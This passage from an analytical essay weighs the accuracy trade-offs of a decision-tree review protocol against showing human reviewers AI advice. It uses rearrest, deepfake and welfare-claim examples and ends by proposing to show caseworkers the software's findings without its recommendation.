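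Having people record their own answer before they see the AI's doesn't solve this. In the rearrest and deepfake datasets, people did that and could then revise their answers, but the tree still did better. Across the datasets, people tended to stick with their first answer whether or not the AI was right. Judging first may protect them from automation bias, but it can also make them reluctant to change their answer.

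The objection is stronger when the reviewer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the tree was right 11.9 percentage points less often than people with advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the tree was right 10.4 points more often than people with advice.

Whether that trade is good depends on how much harm each mistake does. In 1,000 average cases from these datasets, the AI correctly contradicts the first person in about 210 and wrongly contradicts them in about 130. The tree gets about 78 more of the 210 right than advice does, but about 43 fewer of the 130. Advice therefore does less harm than the tree if leaving a machine's error in place is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as overturning one of its correct decisions. An agency that reviews only refusals, and considers a wrongful refusal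 ten times as bad as a wrongful award, might do better to show its caseworkers the software's answer. It could also keep the tree but let either caseworker reverse a refusal, although that would increase wrongful awards.

The objection is also stronger when the AI has found something the reviewer would miss. For example, if the law students who checked debt cases had seen none of the AI assistant's work, they would have had to go back to searching the pages themselves.

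An agency can often give a caseworker the software's findings without its recommendation. For example, it could show her the payslip on page 40 that doesn't match the declared wage, but not whether the software recommended refusing the claim. She would also need the rest of the file, because seeing only the damaging documents can influence her as much as a recommendation. Berger and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but an agency could use seeded claims to compare how much harm remains under it, ordinary advice and the tree.
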